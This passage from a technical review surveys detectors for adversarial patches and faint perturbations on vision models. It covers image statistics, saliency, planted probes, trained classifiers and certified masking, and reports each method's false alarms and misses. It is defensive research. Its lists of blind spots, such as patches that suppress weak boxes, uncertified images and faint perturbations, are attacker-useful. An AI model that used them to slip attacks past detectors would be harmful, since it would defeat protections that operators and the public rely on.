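Here p(u, v) is how often brightness u in one block coincides with brightness v at the same position in the other, and p(u) and p(v) are how often each brightness occurs separately. Suppose half the pixels in each block are dark and half are bright. The mutual information is log 2 if dark always coincides with dark, and 0 if the two blocks are unrelated. Neighbouring parts of a photograph are usually related, so a sharp drop in mutual information between them suggests something foreign is present.

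A clear sky or a white wall also has low mutual information, because a block with almost no variation shares almost no information with its neighbours. Wang and colleagues identify this as a cause of false positives and adjust the heatmap for how much each area varies. The second heatmap marks places where edges abruptly change direction or strength, at three levels of magnification. This helps detect patches that match the background's colours but have an unnatural outline.

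APEX averages the two heatmaps and selects the top 15% of pixels. As with ODDR, this selects part of every image, so a later step is needed to avoid flagging clean images. A general-purpose segmentation model called SAM divides the image into regions such as a face, a sleeve or a bag. APEX labels a region a patch if the selected pixels cover more than 70% of it.

When Wang and colleagues removed one heatmap at a time, they got the following results:

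| Version of APEX | Conspicuous patch: found | Conspicuous patch: false positives | Naturalistic patch: found | Naturalistic patch: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heatmaps | 82% | 6% | 68% | 11% |
| Without the edge heatmap | 94% | 24% | 76% | 33% |
| Without the blur heatmap | 62% | 1% | 54% | 6% |

The edge heatmap cuts false positives from 24% to 6% but makes APEX miss another 11 or 12 of every 100 conspicuous patches. An operator with people to review flagged images might reasonably leave the heatmap out.

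These percentages measure how accurately APEX outlines patches, so they differ from an operator's detection and false-alarm rates. A patch counts as found only if APEX's outline overlaps it well, so a detector that only had to flag the image could do better. The false positives are patched images in which APEX also marked a sizeable area outside the patch. The study gives no comparable rate for clean photographs.

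In the main comparison, APEX did worst on a flower-shaped patch, which it found in 62% of cases. Wang and colleagues also made separate test sets for patches smaller than 32 × 32 pixels, patches with irregular outlines, and patches placed on similarly busy backgrounds. APEX did better than three older methods on all of these sets, and one of the three failed completely.

Busy patterns also cause problems. On paintings of people with added patches, APEX found 78% of the patches but had a false-positive rate of 28%. Cubist paintings were especially difficult, and APEX often marked the subject's face as a patch. Ordinary patterned clothes had a smaller effect. In tests with a printed patch 28 centimetres wide, the attack still succeeded in 6.3% of images when the wearer had striped clothes and 7.0% when the clothes were checked. It succeeded in at most 3.7% in the main tests, where people wore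 plain white shirts.

Finding the patches took 3.6 to 6.0 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor. That may be acceptable for checking uploaded photographs, but it is too slow for use in a moving vehicle.

### Regions that dominate the model's response

The second design searches for small regions with a disproportionate influence on the model's answer. A patterned shirt may look unusual, but it rarely has that much influence. *SentiNet* (2018) and *Jujutsu* (2023), two early examples, find the most influential region with a saliency map, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to the answer. They then paste this region into clean images. If the model gives the same answer for those images, the region probably contains a patch, because attackers usually want a patch to work in any picture.

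The pasting test can flag an ordinary object as a patch. If a clean photograph shows a goldfish, the most influential region is probably the fish, and pasting the fish into a picture of a kitchen may also lead the model to answer "goldfish". Jujutsu reduces this risk by pasting the region over a part of the new image that has little influence on the model's answer, so the kitchen remains visible and can still affect the result. The Jujutsu paper reports a detection rate of about 96% and a false-alarm rate of 3.3%. Both methods have trouble detecting a patch that works in only one image, since pasting it elsewhere may have no effect.

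A filter can also cover the suspicious region and check whether the model's answer changes. Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, tested an older detector of this kind, Themis, on ImageNet. It was 97.7% accurate at separating clean images from images with a single successful patch. With two patches, its accuracy fell to 63.9%, probably because covering one patch left the other in place. Its accuracy was also only 59.2% for single patches that failed to change the model's answer, though an operator would want to know about failed attacks. Methods with a mathematical guarantee also cover parts of the image, but they do so systematically, without first having to find a suspicious region.

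Themis also needs a cut-off for how strong the model's internal activity must be for a region to count as suspicious. A fixed cut-off can be wrong for a new dataset, and an attacker who knows it can try to stay below it. SpaNN instead applies 20 cut-offs and uses how the regions above the cut-off change from one to the next.

SpaNN starts with the first layer of the vision model, which responds to simple features such as edges and colours. It adds up the layer's responses at each position in the image to make a single activity map. It sets 20 cut-offs, from 0% to 95% of the strongest activity in the map, in steps of 5%. For each cut-off, it marks the positions that reach it and groups adjacent marked positions into clusters, discarding groups of fewer than four. It then records the number of marked positions, the number of clusters, the average distance between positions in a cluster, and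 how much that distance varies between clusters. These 80 numbers go into a small neural network, which gives the image a score from 0 to 1.

Suppose the strongest activity in a clean street scene is 100, and the edges of buildings and cars reach up to 60. At a cut-off of 50% of the maximum, many of these edges remain marked. If someone adds a patch with an activity of 200, the same edges reach at most 30% of the new maximum, so the 50% cut-off removes them and leaves only a dense cluster at the patch. Byrd Victorica and colleagues found in all four of their datasets that, as the cut-off rises, the number of marked positions falls earlier in attacked images than in clean ones.

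Clean images can show the same pattern. A lit sign at night or a small, brightly patterned object on a plain wall would produce one compact area of strong activity, so these images are the most likely to cause false alarms. The detector is likely to miss patches that cause little more activity than their surroundings. It could also miss very small patches, because they may occupy fewer than four positions in the activity map.

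Byrd Victorica and colleagues report the share of images that SpaNN correctly sorted as clean or attacked, using equal numbers of each. The table shows these accuracies for attacks that misled the vision model.

| Dataset | Size of a single patch | Accuracy with one patch | Accuracy with two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA (people outdoors) | 20% of the box around each object | 90.2% | 95.1% |
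| Pascal VOC (everyday objects) | 20% of the box around each object | 86.1% | 91.2% |
| ImageNet (photographs of many subjects) | 32 × 32 pixels | 96.7% | 96.6% |

For INRIA and Pascal VOC, each of the two patches covered 10% of the box. SpaNN doesn't lose accuracy when there are several patches, which is its main advantage over Themis.

Detectors with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how many false alarms they raise and how many attacks they miss. In the INRIA test with one patch, the attack misled the vision model in 66 of 288 photographs. SpaNN was 90.2% accurate on these 66 images and their 66 clean originals, which amounts to 13 errors (calculated from the published shares). If all 13 were false alarms, SpaNN would have caught every attack with a false-alarm rate of 20%; if all were misses, it would have caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms. Byrd Victorica and colleagues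 describe the false-alarm rate in this test as very low, so most of the errors were probably misses. The table also shows each detector at its best setting, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the attacks.

*Saliuitl*, a related method by the same researchers, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, adds a repair step. It uses the scan of cut-offs to decide whether an image contains a patch and, if so, looks for the patch and paints over it. The paper reports the recovery rate, which is the share of successful attacks after which the correct output returned, and the share of clean images for which the defence spoiled the output. These figures set limits on the detection and false-alarm rates, which an operator needs. Because Saliuitl alters only images it has flagged, the detection rate must be at least as high as the recovery rate, and the false-alarm rate must be at least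 as high as the share of spoiled images.

For a single square patch on ImageNet, Saliuitl recovered 88.7% of outputs and spoiled 0.7% of clean ones. On INRIA, it recovered 59.1% and spoiled 1.5%. PAD and Jedi, two older methods that try to repair every image, recovered about 30% on INRIA but spoiled 30% and 45% of clean outputs. This comparison supports Byrd Victorica and colleagues' argument that an explicit detection step is worthwhile because most real inputs are not attacked.

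Saliuitl is less effective against some patch shapes. With triangular patches on ImageNet, it recovered only 50.7% of outputs and spoiled 6.1% of clean ones. Byrd Victorica and colleagues suspect the vision model's square filters are the cause. Both SpaNN and Saliuitl need access to the model's internal activity and a separately trained detection network for each new setting. Their papers report tests only on convolutional networks, an established type of vision model, and leave transformers, which many current vision-language models use, to future work.

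### Objects planted as probes

The third design adds something to the image and observes how the model reacts. *Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023; final version 2025) uses two kinds of small added pictures, called canaries and woodpeckers. A canary is an object that the model recognises easily in a clean image but tends to overlook when a patch is nearby. A woodpecker strengthens the features of a hidden object so that the model can detect it again.

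A patch might hide its wearer from a surveillance camera that should report every person. To catch this, the filter first runs the model as usual and looks for boxes whose confidence was too low for the model to report, between 0.05 and 0.5 for one common detection model. It merges overlapping boxes, then copies the image and places a canary, such as a 60 × 60 pixel picture of a zebra, in or next to each remaining box. Finally, it runs the model on the copy and flags the original image if the model misses any of the canaries.

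APEX uses the same clue in its first step, which Wang and colleagues say was inspired by the canary method. Both methods are therefore vulnerable to a patch that suppresses the hidden person's box completely, because APEX then has no region to examine and the canary method has nowhere to put a probe. An image with no weak boxes passes as clean without a second run.

An ordinary picture of a zebra would be too robust to serve as a canary, so Feng and colleagues adjust its pixels using a few dozen attacked images and their clean originals. The adjustment minimises the following quantity:

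L = λ × L(clean) − L(attacked)

L(clean) is large if the model fails to recognise the canary in clean images, and L(attacked) is large if the same failure occurs in attacked ones. Minimising L therefore produces a canary that the model recognises in clean images and misses in attacked ones. The weight λ is greater than 1, which gives clean images more influence and prevents the canary from becoming too fragile. Raising λ should produce fewer false alarms but more misses. It affects the same balance as the alarm threshold, and the developer has to choose it before deployment.

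A woodpecker usually starts as random noise. Feng and colleagues adjust it so that the model detects the objects in an attacked image that it detects in the clean version. The filter places the woodpecker near the weak boxes, as it does with a canary, and flags the image if the model then detects a new person.

Both probes can cause false alarms when the model is uncertain for reasons unrelated to an attack. A mannequin, a poster of a person or a coat on a hook can produce a weak box in a clean image, and the model might miss the canary if the area around the box is cluttered. False alarms are more likely in crowded scenes because a single missed canary raises an alarm. If the model missed each canary in clean images 1% of the time, independently of the others, a scene with ten weak boxes would have an almost 10% chance of causing a false alarm. The woodpecker is most likely to cause a false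 alarm when the model has missed a real person because of darkness or an obstruction. The woodpecker helps the model detect the person, and the filter treats the new detection as evidence of an attack.

Feng and colleagues tested the probes with four attacks and five detection models, on more than ten thousand images that included photographs of physical scenes. They used only one attack to make each set of probes, so most of the tests involved attacks that were new to the filter. They summarise the results as a high F1 score, which combines precision and the detection rate:

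F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

They also describe the false-alarm rates as low. An F1 score, like precision, depends on how common attacks are, so an operator would learn more from the share of clean frames from their own camera that the filter flags.

A check takes about 0.1 seconds per image, far less than APEX, and leaves the vision model unchanged. The filter can also choose the object and its position at random, so an attacker who knows the method cannot prepare for one fixed probe. Wang and colleagues object that the added pictures reduce image quality. This matters if the system uses the altered copy, but a filter that only flags images can discard the copy and keep the original output.

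### Classifiers trained on known patches

The remaining design trains a detector on many examples of patches so that it learns what they have in common. This approach relies on future patches resembling those in the training data. Clean images are therefore most likely to cause false alarms when they contain something similar, such as an abstract poster, a patterned shirt or a bright sticker. Adding many such images to the clean training data should help, although no developer can collect every pattern that people wear or print.

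Such a detector can be fast and simple to add, but it may fail on new kinds of patches. Wang and colleagues tested SAC, an older method that trains a network to outline patches. Its detection rates were 27% to 38% on three conspicuous patches, but only 10%, 6% and 1% on three naturalistic ones. APEX, which needs no training on patches, had detection rates of 62% to 82% on the same six.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested NAPGuard, a 2024 detector that adapts a fast object detection model to draw boxes around patches. Its developers tried to make it learn features that different patches share and suppress natural image features that could distract it. In a balanced test on INRIA with a naturalistic patch, NAPGuard classified 65.9% of images correctly, compared with 90.2% for SpaNN and the 50% expected from random guessing. Its accuracy rose to 88.7% with four patches in each ImageNet image,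 perhaps because it needs to recognise only one of them. In both this comparison and the one with SAC, the researchers were testing rivals to their own methods, so independent tests would be more convincing.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also used a benchmark that groups patches by how hard they should be to recognise for a detector trained on other patches. NAPGuard's performance dropped clearly from the middle group to the hardest, while SpaNN's hardly changed. However, the hardest group contains 584 attacked images and only 16 clean ones, so one false alarm changes the measured false-alarm rate by more than 6 percentage points. This makes the benchmark nearly useless for choosing an alarm threshold, though it can still show whether a detector recognises new patches.

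Kumar and Agarwal's 2026 study addresses the same question. It separates patches that appear in the detector's training data from those that don't, and includes versions with and without the natural noise that can make a patch more effective. Accuracy alone is a poor measure on their collection because patched images outnumber clean ones ten to one, so a detector that flagged every image would be 91% accurate.

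A detector can perform worse on a new patch even if it has not memorised the old ones. Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained one version of SpaNN on clean and patched images, and another on clean images, with random numbers labelled as abnormal in place of attacks. The table compares the two versions on a conspicuous patch, made with the same method as the first version's training patches, and on a naturalistic patch new to both. Two of the figures combine published accuracies for successful and failed attacks.

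| Dataset and training | Conspicuous patch | Naturalistic patch |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA, trained with patches | 97.6% | about 91.7% |
| INRIA, trained on clean images only | 96.2% | 87.5% |
| Pascal VOC, trained with patches | 95.7% | about 85.2% |
| Pascal VOC, trained on clean images only | 84.2% | 71.7% |

The version trained with patches is less accurate on the naturalistic patch, as expected if it had learned what the conspicuous one looks like. But the version that had never seen a patch loses even more accuracy, so at least part of the drop must come from the naturalistic patch being harder to distinguish from an ordinary object. Training on known patches still helped detect the new one, especially on Pascal VOC, which has more varied scenes. A developer with a few examples of real attacks should train the detector on them, then test it on patches from a different source.

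### Typical errors of the four designs

The table combines failures that the studies report with others that follow from how each design works.

| Design | Property of patches it relies on | Likely false alarms | Likely misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics (ODDR, APEX) | The patch's texture, colours or edges differ from its surroundings | Striped or checked clothes, abstract art, a single detailed object on a plain background | Tiny patches, irregular outlines, patches that match a busy background |
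| The model's response (SentiNet, Jujutsu, SpaNN, Saliuitl) | A small region has an unusually strong effect on the model | Small salient objects such as lit signs, or a clean image's main subject | Tiny or triangular patches, naturalistic patches, and, for the pasting test, patches that work in only one image |
| Planted probes (canary, woodpecker) | A patch disturbs the detection of other objects nearby, and a suitable probe can counteract it | Crowded or cluttered scenes, mannequins and posters, people the model had missed for innocent reasons | Patches that leave no weak box, or whose effect doesn't reach the probe |
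| Classifiers trained on known patches (SAC, NAPGuard, Kumar and Agarwal's detectors) | New patches resemble those in the training data | Posters, stickers and printed fabrics that look like training patches | New patch styles, especially naturalistic ones |

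## Detecting patches with a mathematical guarantee

The detectors in the previous section each depend on a property that most patches have, so an attacker who knows the detector can look for a patch that lacks that property. *ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie) reports that older defences kept a model's answers correct on about 70% of ImageNet photographs under attack, but on only about 50% once the attacker knew how the defence processed the image.

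Certified detection covers patches of any appearance up to a stated size. For some clean images, a developer can prove that the filter will flag the result whenever such a patch misleads the model. However, the method raises many false alarms and requires many extra runs of the model.

### How covering masks work

The filter makes several copies of the image and blanks out a different square in each. The developer chooses these squares, called masks, so that at least one completely covers a patch of the stated size wherever it lies. The model classifies the original image and every masked copy. Under the simplest rule, plain agreement, the filter flags the image if any copy gets a different label from the original.

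If the image is 224 × 224 pixels and the patch is at most 32 × 32, nine masks of 96 × 96 pixels are enough to ensure that at least one covers the whole patch. The masks start at pixels 0, 64 and 128 across the image, and at the same three positions down it. In each direction, a mask that starts at pixel 0 ends at pixel 95, so it covers any patch that starts between 0 and 64. The next covers patches that start between 64 and 128, and the third covers those that start between 128 and 192, the last position where a 32-pixel patch fits. The masks have to overlap, or neither of two neighboring masks would fully cover a patch on the border between them.

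For example, two photographs might each show a speed limit sign for 50. An attacker has put a sticker on each sign so that it appears 70 pixels from the left of the image and 40 from the top. Only the top middle mask covers the sticker completely. The table shows what could happen if the attacker controls the model's answer whenever any of the sticker is visible.

| Image | Label without a mask | Label with the top middle masked | Labels of the other eight copies | Result |
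|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign A, clean | 50 | 50 | 50 | Passes |
| Sign A with sticker | 100 | 50 | 100 | Flagged |
| Sign B, clean | 50 | 100 | 50 | Flagged (false alarm) |
| Sign B with sticker | 100 | 100 | 100 | Passes (missed attack) |

The filter is certain to catch a harmful sticker on sign A, for the following reasons:

1. The attacked image differs from the clean one only inside the patch.
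2. At least one mask covers the whole patch.
3. That mask blanks out every pixel the attacker changed, so the masked copy of the attacked image is identical to the same masked copy of the clean image.
4. The model gives identical images the same label. All masked copies of the clean sign have the correct label, so this copy of the attacked sign has it too.
5. If the patch makes the model misread the unmasked image, the label no longer matches this copy's label, and the filter flags the image. If the patch doesn't make the model misread the image, it has done no harm.

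Let x be the clean image, x′ the attacked image, M the mask that covers the patch, f the model and y the correct label. Then x′ with mask M equals x with mask M, so f(x′ with M) = f(x with M) = y. If f(x′) ≠ y, the model gives x′ different labels with and without the mask. This holds whatever pattern is printed on the patch and whatever the attacker knows, even if the attacker controls all eight other copies.

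The proof fails for sign B at step 4. The top middle mask hides part of the number, so the model reads that copy of the clean sign as 100. An attacker who places the sticker there only has to make the model read the other copies as 100 too.

A clean image is therefore certified under plain agreement if the model gives every masked copy the correct label. Checking this requires the clean image and its correct label, so a developer can do it only on labelled test images before deployment. In operation, the filter cannot determine whether an incoming photograph resembles sign A or sign B. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) therefore describes the guarantee as statistical. If 70% of test images are certified, about 70% of future images should have the same protection, as long as they are similar to the test images.

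The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of all test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Under plain agreement, a correctly classified image without a certificate always causes a false alarm when it is clean, as sign B does. A model that classifies masked images more accurately therefore reduces both false alarms and possible misses.

### From tiny images to ImageNet

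*Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) introduced certified detection of patches, using very small images and patches of 5 × 5 pixels. On 28 × 28-pixel handwritten digits, its filter moves a 7 × 7 grey square across the image one pixel at a time, producing 22 × 22 = 484 masked copies. The square is two pixels wider than the patch, so for any patch there is a 3 × 3 block of neighbouring copies that each hide it completely.

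For each of these blocks, the filter scores every label by averaging the model's confidence across the nine copies after dropping the lowest value. The block votes for a label whose score reaches a threshold, such as 0.9, and abstains if there is none. The filter flags the image if different blocks vote for different labels. A clean image is certified if every block votes for the correct label. If even one block abstains, the image can't be certified, because an attacker could put the patch there and control all the other votes.

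Because the votes are counted by block, one misclassified copy doesn't cause a false alarm. The confidence threshold sets the balance between false alarms and certificates. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, a high threshold left 92.4% of clean images both correctly labelled and unflagged, but certified accuracy was only 43.8%. With a low threshold, the figures were 78.8% and 77.6%. Lowering the threshold can only add votes, so the drop in the first figure comes from false alarms. Per 100 clean images, the low threshold caused about 14 more false alarms and certified about 34 more images.

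Minority Reports is impractical for larger images. Moving a mask one pixel at a time across a 224 × 224 image to catch a 32 × 32 patch would take 36,481 runs of the model. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reduces the computation by masking the model's internal features instead of its pixels. The model extracts the features once, and the filter repeats only the final step of turning them into a label, which takes little computation. On CIFAR-10, this took about a hundredth of the computation of Minority Reports.

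For this to work, a patch must affect only a limited number of features. Xiang and Mittal therefore used a model in which each feature depends on an area of only 33 × 33 pixels. The width of the mask, counted in features, is:

w = (p + r − 1) ÷ s, rounded up

Here p is the width of the patch, r is the width of the image area used to compute each feature, and s is the distance between neighbouring areas. With p = 32, r = 33 and s = 8, the mask must be 8 features wide.

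PatchGuard++ flags an image only if a masked prediction differs from the unmasked one and has confidence above a threshold. Ignoring low-confidence disagreements avoids many false alarms, but it also means a clean image is certified only if every masked prediction is correct and has confidence above the threshold. On ImageNet, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 raised certified accuracy from 28.0% to 39.0%, while the share of clean images correctly labelled and not flagged fell only from 62.9% to 60.9%. That is a good tradeoff, but both results are low because a model limited to small areas of an image cannot relate distant parts to each other.

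Huang and colleagues' PatchCensor removed this restriction by using a vision transformer, which divides the image into squares that all exchange information with one another. PatchCensor masks a region by leaving its squares out of the exchange. If the squares are 16 pixels wide, a 32-pixel patch can touch up to three of them in each direction, so the mask is 3 × 3 squares. A 224 × 224 image has 14 × 14 squares, which gives 12 × 12 = 144 positions for the mask. The filter then applies the plain agreement rule, with no confidence threshold or retraining.

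This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet to 67.1% or 69.4% (the paper gives both figures). Huang and colleagues report clean accuracy of 81.8%, the same as for the unprotected model. However, they ignore flags when calculating clean accuracy, whereas McCoyd and colleagues counted a flagged clean image as an error. If the model classifies 81.8% of images correctly and 69.4% are both correct and certified, the filter must raise false alarms on the 12.4% that are correct but not certified.

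ViP, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a transformer trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. Masks disrupt this model less, and certified detection on ImageNet was up to about 16 percentage points higher than with PatchCensor. Li and colleagues also extended the method to two patches. Because the patches can be far apart, the mask has to be much larger, and it wraps around from one edge of the image to the opposite edge. For two 32-pixel patches, the mask measures 10 × 10 squares and hides about half of the image.

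PatchCensor and ViP guarantee only that they will flag patches that change the model's answer. Suppose the model mistakes a cliff warning for a sign that lifts the speed limit. The filter might flag the clean photograph because its masked copies receive different labels. An attacker can then add a patch that makes every copy receive the same wrong label, which removes the flag without changing the model's answer. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, use this example to argue that a certificate should cover every harmful answer, whether or not the patch caused the original error. Under that stricter definition, checking only that the copies' labels match protects almost no misread images. In one of their tests, the model misread 8,751 ImageNet photographs, and only one of them had masked copies that all received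 the correct label.

### HiCert and doubtful copies

Zhou and colleagues' method, HiCert, can protect images like sign B. When a mask causes an error, the model's confidence in its answer is often low, so HiCert treats low confidence as a reason to flag the image.

| Method | Flags an image if | Certifies a clean image if |
|---|---|---|
| Minority Reports | blocks of masked copies vote for more than one label | every block votes for the correct label |
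| PatchGuard++ | a masked prediction disagrees with the unmasked one and is above the confidence threshold | every masked prediction is correct and above the threshold |
| Plain agreement (PatchCensor, ViP) | any masked copy disagrees | all masked copies agree on the correct label |
| HiCert | any masked copy disagrees, or agrees with confidence below the threshold | every masked copy with a wrong label has confidence below the threshold |

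The entry for plain agreement uses the stricter definition of a certificate. PatchCensor and ViP also certify a misclassified image if all its copies get the same wrong label, but then the guarantee covers only a change of label.

Suppose the model classifies the masked copy of clean sign B as 100 with a confidence of 0.6, and HiCert's threshold is 0.8. HiCert now certifies the sign. If an attacker puts a sticker in the area that mask covers, the masked copy and its confidence of 0.6 stay the same. Even if the attacker makes the model classify every other copy as 100 with high confidence, HiCert still finds one copy below 0.8 and flags the image.

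As before, the general proof uses the mask that hides the patch, which makes the masked copy identical to the clean image's copy under the same mask. If the model labels this copy correctly, any harmful answer on the unmasked image disagrees with that label, so the filter flags the image. If the model labels the copy incorrectly, the certificate guarantees that its confidence is below the threshold. The filter then flags the image either because the label disagrees with the unmasked answer or because it agrees with too little confidence.

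Raising the confidence threshold has opposite effects in PatchGuard++ and HiCert. In PatchGuard++, fewer disagreements trigger an alarm, which reduces both false alarms and certificates, whereas HiCert flags more images, which increases both. At a threshold of 0, both methods reduce to a plain agreement check. At a threshold of 1, HiCert certifies every image only because it flags every image, so the guarantee has no practical use.

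### The price of more certificates

Zhou and colleagues compared the three rules on ImageNet with the same model and the same 36 masks. The model classifies 82.5% of the clean images correctly, so certified accuracy cannot exceed that. The patch is 32 × 32 pixels, about 2% of the image. The last column, calculated from their detailed results, gives the false-alarm rate over all clean images, including those the model misclassifies.

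| Rule and confidence threshold | Certified accuracy | False alarms among correctly read clean images | Misread clean images that pass | False-alarm rate, all clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 80.3% | 8% |
| Plain agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 37.9% | 24% |
| HiCert, 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 21.3% | 35% |
| HiCert, 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 6.1% | 57% |
| HiCert, 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 1.3% | 86% |

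The share of misread clean images that pass shows how many of the model's own errors reach the next part of the system without a flag. It is not a missed-attack rate, because nobody attacked these images. Among clean images that pass, the model's answer is correct 91.3% of the time with plain agreement and 97.5% of the time with HiCert at 0.8.

Attacks can be missed only on images without a certificate. Under plain agreement, 30.7% of all test images, whether read correctly or not, lack one. With HiCert, the share falls to 18.4% at a threshold of 0.5, 6.2% at 0.8 and 2.5% at 0.9. These figures are upper limits on the share of images where a patch could go undetected.

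Each step adds more false alarms per additional image protected. Moving from plain agreement to HiCert at a threshold of 0.5 protects another 12 of every 100 images and adds about 11 false alarms per 100 clean images. Raising the threshold to 0.8 protects 12 more but adds 22 false alarms. Raising it again to 0.9 protects fewer than 4 more and adds about 30 false alarms, which seems hard to justify. Zhou and colleagues suggest 0.8 for safety-critical uses and a lower threshold where false alarms matter more.

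Even the plain agreement check flags about a quarter of clean images in this test. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes frequent use of the fallback as a general weakness of certified detection. Certified repair, the alternative, guarantees a correct answer despite the patch but generally succeeds on fewer images.

An image without a certificate is not necessarily vulnerable, because the proof assumes an attacker with complete control over every copy that shows any of the patch. Zhou and colleagues tested this by attacking 500 images from each of three collections, counting the defence as failing on an image if even one harmful version escaped a flag. Among the images that plain agreement could not certify, the attack succeeded on almost all of those from ImageNet, using 32-pixel patches, and on more than a quarter of the German road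 signs. The attack targeted only the vision model, so an attacker who knew about the filter might do better. For photographs like those in ImageNet, an operator should treat an image without a certificate as unprotected.

### Images that are hard to certify

Zhou and colleagues found two main kinds of images that HiCert failed to certify even at a threshold of 0.9. Some contain more than one object. In a photograph of a flagpole beside a church, a mask over the flag made the model answer "church" with a confidence of 0.96. Others contain a single object whose identity depends on one detail. When a mask hid the dial of a combination lock, the model called it a padlock with a confidence of 0.95. Both answers reasonably describe what remains visible, so a more accurate model would not necessarily help.

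Road signs have the same problem, because a sign's meaning can depend on a few digits. The model that Zhou and colleagues used for German signs was 97.5% accurate, much better than the ImageNet model, but plain agreement achieved a certified accuracy of only 74.3%. It raised false alarms on almost 24% of the clean signs that the model classified correctly, compared with 16% on ImageNet. HiCert at 0.8 increased certified accuracy on the signs to 91.7%.

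Results also depend on the model. The main ImageNet results come from a transformer trained to reconstruct hidden parts of images, as in ViP. HiCert's certified accuracy at 0.8 was 82.0% with that model, 70.1% with an ordinary vision transformer of similar accuracy, and 73.6% with a convolutional network. An operator who cannot change the deployed model should therefore expect results that differ from the best published ones. The operator can measure them with only labelled clean images, since neither the certificates nor the false-alarm rate requires examples of attacks.

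Zhou and colleagues also noticed that HiCert often flags one image and passes another that looks very similar. They suggest taking several photographs of an item in quick succession before deciding. This could remove many false alarms, but if one unflagged photograph is enough to clear the item, an attacker gets several chances to pass.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof doesn't cover patches larger than the stated size. Size is measured in the image, so a patch gets larger as the camera gets closer. A sticker that covers 2% of the picture covers about 8% when the camera is half as far away. The developer has to choose a size that allows for the closest relevant view, and larger patches require larger masks. When Zhou and colleagues increased the patch from 16 to 112 pixels wide, which is a quarter of the image's area, plain agreement kept about 66% of its original certified accuracy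 on ImageNet, while HiCert at 0.8 kept more than 90%.

The masks must also suit the shape and number of patches. McCoyd and colleagues explain that a filter can handle any shape the developer knows in advance, and a mask that covers a square also covers anything that fits inside it. A long, thin strip is harder to cover, because a square large enough to contain it would hide much of the picture. HiCert can use a set of rectangular masks for strips, or two masks on each copy to cover two patches. The table shows how these options performed on 5,000 ImageNet images with patches covering 1% of the image in total.

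| Patches the masks must cover | Certified accuracy | False alarms among correctly read clean images |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 82.0% | 47.1% |
| One rectangle of any proportions | 81.1% | 55.6% |
| Two squares | 80.2% | 61.2% |

Protecting against a second patch hardly changes certified accuracy, but it adds 14 false alarms per 100 correctly read images. An operator who expects only one patch would avoid many false alarms by specifying that in advance, at the risk that an attacker uses two.

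HiCert runs the model on every masked copy of an image, which took 155 milliseconds per image with 36 masks, compared with 4 milliseconds for the unprotected model. Using fewer, larger masks reduced the time to 39 milliseconds with nine masks and 20 with four. The share of certified images stayed almost the same, but false alarms among correctly read images rose by about 5% with four masks. A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, so on this hardware only the version with four masks could check every frame.

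Most published results are for classification, where the model gives the whole image one label and it is easy to tell whether two answers agree. Other tasks need a different definition of agreement. If a mask hides a pedestrian, an object detection model should report one person fewer, and a vision-language model may describe the same scene in different words. Researchers have applied the plain agreement rule to segmentation, but Zhou and colleagues leave extending HiCert to segmentation and video for future work. The certified accuracies above therefore do not apply to a driving system or a software agent that reads screenshots.

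Finally, the proof requires a mask that removes everything the attacker changed. With a faint perturbation, part of the change remains in every masked copy. The copies may still disagree and cause the filter to flag the image, but the proof does not guarantee this.

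## Finding faint perturbations and unfamiliar images

A faint perturbation leaves no patch to detect or mask, so a detector has to measure the perturbation's effect on the vision model instead. Many of the same measurements can reveal unfamiliar images, but the two tasks differ because an attacked image may not register as unfamiliar at all.

### Comparing answers before and after a transformation

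An attacker fits a faint perturbation closely to one model, so blurring the image or reducing its colours can destroy the effect. The captioning filter in the first section relies on this fragility. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, list feature squeezing, a 2017 method, among the early detectors of this kind. It stores each colour less precisely or smooths the image, then compares the model's answers before and after. A simple score adds up the changes in the model's probabilities:

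score = Σ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(T(x))|

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to label i, x is the image and T(x) is the transformed image. Suppose the model gives a clean photograph probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for fox, and smoothing changes them to 0.86, 0.11 and 0.03. The score is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08. An attacked version might get 0.04, 0.95 and 0.01 before smoothing and 0.70, 0.27 and 0.03 after, for a score of 1.36.

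The hard part is deciding how strongly to transform the image. In *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2017) tried different numbers of colour levels on ImageNet photographs. With two levels, the detector caught 94 of every 100 attacked images but raised about 70 false alarms. With six levels, it caught 85 and raised about 8, and with ten it caught 67 and raised about 3 (calculated from the published precision and detection rates). Two levels worked best for handwritten digits because those images are so simple.

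Liang and colleagues therefore let the image determine the treatment. Their filter measures how varied the image is by its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ)

In this formula, pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness i. An image with two equally common brightness levels has an entropy of 1, and one that uses all 256 levels equally has an entropy of 8. The filter reduces images with an entropy below 4 to two levels, those between 4 and 5 to four levels, and the rest to six levels with some smoothing. It flags an image if this changes the model's label. The filter has no alarm threshold, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms has to weaken the filter itself.

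Against one of the strongest attacks of the time, the filter detected 98.9% of attacked digits with a false-alarm rate of 0.9%. It detected 89.6% of attacked ImageNet photographs when the attack changed colour values by one step out of 255, but only 78.9% at two steps, probably because more of the perturbation survived the transformation. It also raised 88 or 89 false alarms on 1,489 clean photographs, or about 6%. The clean photographs showed only zebras, pandas and cabs. Bold markings like a zebra's survive colour reduction well, so images that depend on fine detail are likely to raise more false alarms.

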